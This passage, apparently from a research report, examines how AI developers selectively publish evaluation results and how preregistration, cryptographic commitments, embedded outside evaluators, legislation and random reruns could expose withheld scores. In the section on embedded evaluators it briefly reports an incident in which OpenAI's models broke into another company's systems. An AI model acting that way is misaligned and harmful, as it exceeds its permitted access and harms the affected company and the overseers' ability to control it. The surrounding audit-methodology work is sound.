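| Copas model, funnel plots, PET-PEESE | Reliable standard errors | Numbers of items and attempts, and results by item |
| Corrections for best-of-k selection | The number of variants and the correlation between their scores | Both figures |
| Inference from a missing result | Whether the developer ran the test | A list of all evaluations run |

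Corrections would be much more reliable if developers disclosed how many evaluations they ran and how many they published in each score range. In the invented example, the developer ran 80 evaluations and published all 40 results below 30% but only 10 of the 40 above it. Those counts give ω = 0.25 by simple division, without revealing any withheld score. The analyst can then reweight the published results, as Mathur and VanderWeele do, and estimate the mean with a standard error of about 2.2 points, compared with 4.5 points when the model estimates ω. Seeing all 80 scores would lower the standard error only to 1.8. The reweighted estimate would still be too low if the developer was most likely to hide its worst scores.

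### Registering evaluations in advance

A developer that writes its list of tests after testing can leave off the ones that went badly. Preregistration prevents this by recording the plan before the test. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol in which evaluators choose their goals, methods and analysis, submit the plan to a time-stamped repository, and only then collect data. They then file a report alongside the plan and explain any departures from it. Comparing the plans with the reports would show which planned evaluations have no reported result. If the plan also specifies which results the developer will publish, it fixes the publication rule before testing.

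Evaluators could cheat by running a test first and registering a matching plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues expect public registration to discourage this, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan. Registering tests for models that don't exist yet rules out this kind of cheating. For *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers registered their data sets, 11 configurations and rules for choosing models on 25 March 2026, then tested the six eligible models released after that. A developer could do the same by committing now to a set of tests for its next model and to publishing the scores.

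A developer might also drop a bad result by calling the test invalid. The protocol for auditing AI research agents in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) prevents this by counting every audit started, including incomplete ones, against an error allowance fixed in advance. The same rule would reveal how many variants a developer tested to get a best-of-k score.

Registered Reports in psychology give a rough measure of how much advance commitment to publish can change. Journals decide whether to publish these papers before anyone knows the results. According to tairc's *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results*, one comparison found that 44% of them supported their hypothesis, against 96% of conventional papers. If the two groups tested equally plausible hypotheses and differed only in selection, conventional journals would be (4/96)/(56/44), or 0.03, times as likely to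 publish an unsupportive result as a supportive one. That is close to Andrews and Kasy's estimate for economics experiments. However, authors may choose riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports, which would explain part of the gap.

Preregistration of AI evaluations is still rare. The database behind *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to a preregistration, and Reuel and colleagues found it filled for 0.0% of benchmarks, though some plans may exist without a link. Carro and colleagues say that someone will need to maintain a repository for their protocol. They do not recommend the protocol for very short timelines, which are common before a model release, and consider it less applicable to human uplift trials. Those trials could use the registration practices of psychology and medicine instead.

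### Better records of published results

STREAM, the standard that Reed and colleagues used to score three developers' reports, covers how developers describe their chemical and biological evaluations. If developers followed it more closely, analysts would have better information about the standard errors and settings of the tests in a system card, but they still would not know how many other tests the developer ran.

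*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format and public database for evaluation results of all kinds. Each record can include who ran the evaluation, the number of samples, the standard error and the output for each question. Contributors cannot change a record once the database has accepted it, and repeated runs stay visible as separate records. In May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results. On average across the 31 formats in which the results arrived, however, only 30% of records gave the number of samples and 23% gave the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.

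The database depends on voluntary contributions, so it has the same selection bias as its sources. It could provide the total number of runs if developers uploaded every run automatically, before anyone decided which scores to publish.

### Commitments that hide the content

Developers may not want rivals or attackers to see their list of tests. A cryptographic commitment lets them lock in the list without showing it. The developer runs the list through a mathematical function, publishes the output, and reveals the list later. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), this works because the output reveals nothing about the list and nobody can later pass off a different list as the original.

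A commitment proves when a developer wrote its list, but not that the list is complete. A developer could commit to ten plans and open only the most flattering one. If all commitments had to go into one public register, readers would see the nine unopened ones. Similarly, if a developer tested 27 variants and registered a commitment to each score, readers would know there were 27 scores even if it opened only one.

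Tests that developers never register are harder to detect. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that could prove a developer ran particular automated evaluations at regular intervals during training. This would show that the required tests took place, but it would not reveal any others the developer ran.

Few people use commitments for evaluation plans. The developer of one tool for committing to evaluation criteria reported a first conversation about a pilot in August 2026, according to Manifund's *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains how commitments can also tie an audit to a particular model, so that a company can't pass with one model and then sell another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judged that hardware checks of this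 kind were one to four years away, and that self-reported evaluations provide "very little confidence" on their own.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone with access to a developer's internal records could count the unpublished results directly. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host outside evaluators with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier trials, both involving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems.

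On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. thezvi, whose blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out these terms, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

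The terms matter because an evaluator who cannot publish unfavourable findings would add another stage of selection. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had, as recently as 5 October, sought strict control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic replied that its previous evaluators control their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

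OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, but the announced topics do not include which results OpenAI publishes in the system card. An evaluator who already has access could check this with little extra work. The evaluator's report would need to give only the number of evaluations run for each hazard, how many results fell on each side of the threshold, and how many from each group were published. These figures would reveal little that a competitor could use, so there would be little reason to redact them.

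### What the law requires

California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries, with results, of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their own safety frameworks. Unfavourable results from these assessments should therefore become public, at least in summary, though developers can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. Developers send summaries of risks from their internal use of models to a state agency instead.

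The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat them. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, developers that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a model report with their evaluation results. They publish a summary where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Charnock and colleagues note that the code also calls for qualified external evaluators. A regulator could therefore see unfavourable results that an outside analyst could not.

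Illinois's SB 315, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, adds an outside check by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the relevant section of the law. These developers must also publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could catch a developer that broke its own reporting promises, but would find few violations if the framework promised little.

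None of these rules appears to require developers to publish a list of every evaluation they have run. The laws that rely on a developer's own framework also let the developer decide which tests count as part of a formal assessment, and so which tests go into the denominator.

### Rerunning a random sample

If a third party obtained the list of 80 evaluations in the invented example and reran 20 chosen at random, the average of those 20 results would estimate the true mean of 30% with a standard error of 3.5 points. Applying a selection model to the 50 published results gives a larger standard error of 4.5 points.

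The third party can also use the sample to estimate ω. It notes which of the 20 evaluations appeared in the system card, then divides the published share of the high results by the published share of the low ones. On average, the system card would include 36% of the evaluations that score above 30% on the rerun and 89% of those that score below it. The ratio is 0.40 instead of 0.25, because sampling error moves about one evaluation in seven across the 30% threshold when it is rerun. Sorting the evaluations by the developer's original scores removes this error, and the third party can then use the reruns to check that the developer reported those scores honestly.

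Twenty draws would still leave ω uncertain. About ten would have original scores above 30%, and the developer would have published two or three of these. If it had published three of ten, the 95% interval for the share published would run from 7% to 65%. An auditor with access to all 80 original scores could calculate that share directly.

The list also lets a third party focus on the unpublished evaluations. Rerunning ten of the 30 and combining the results with the 50 published scores gives an average estimate of 29.5%, with a standard error of about 2.1 points. This is half a point too low because chance lowered the published scores on average, which helped to get them published, and the reruns don't repeat the chance errors that tended to raise the original unpublished scores.

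Reuel and colleagues have both developer and third-party results for 180 model-benchmark pairs, but these cannot replace a random sample. They make up 0.4% of the pairs in the database and were not chosen at random. They also include only scores that developers published, so evidence about withheld scores has to come from asymmetry between the two sets of scores, as in Andrews and Kasy's method. That method requires the developer and the third party to have used identical settings, which nobody can confirm for these pairs because the developers did not report theirs.

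Differences in test settings can affect scores more than selection does. Batzner and colleagues cite MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B. MMLU is so large that the standard error is only 0.4 points. The gap came from different testing software, but a method that assumed identical settings could mistake it for selective publication.

Companies have shown that they can test one another's models. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published evaluations of each other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. But each used its own tests, so neither sampled the evaluations the other had run.

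### Cost, security and fewer tests

Rerunning simple benchmarks is cheap. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating every run in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, or a few dollars per result. Their estimate excludes expenses such as human graders and AI agents that work for hours, which could raise the total by orders of magnitude. For an uplift trial with human participants, an auditor could inspect the original data instead of repeating the trial. Preregistration takes work, but Carro and colleagues argue that planning before expensive data collection avoids waste later, and that registered plans still allow exploration as long as evaluators report departures from them.

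The security objection is strongest for dangerous-capability tests, where outside evaluators want to keep their questions private and developers want to protect their models. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports a live test in which encrypted computation let evaluators run private sets of prompts on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without the developer seeing the prompts or the evaluators seeing the model's internal parameters. For results that are too sensitive to publish, a regulator could hold the full list and publish only the counts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, similarly recommend giving full reports to company boards and in some cases regulators, and redacted versions to the public.

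The hardest objection to answer is that developers might run fewer tests if they had to report them all, as in Herresthal's model. Suppose that the developer in the example can predict its scores and skips half of the 40 evaluations that would come out above 30%. If it accurately reported all 60 evaluations it ran, they would average 25.8%, the same as if it had run all 80 and withheld those 20 results. A reporting duty therefore needs a minimum set of tests that the developer does not choose. Developers could still run exploratory tests outside that set and report how many they ran without publishing each score.

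### When no correction is needed

If a developer publishes every result from a set of evaluations that it could not tailor to the scores it expected, ω is 1 and the ordinary random-effects average needs no correction for selection. The reports also have to use the planned analysis, because journals overstated the benefit of some antidepressants even when all the trials were published. The developer also has to release the same model it tested.

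Outsiders would still have to trust that the list is complete. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, and auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now. A nearly complete list may be good enough for estimating the average. If the developer disclosed 80 results averaging 30% and hid five more averaging 60%, the average of all 85 would be 31.8%, about one standard error above the disclosed average. But the hidden results could include the strongest attack, which matters more than the average when attackers share methods.
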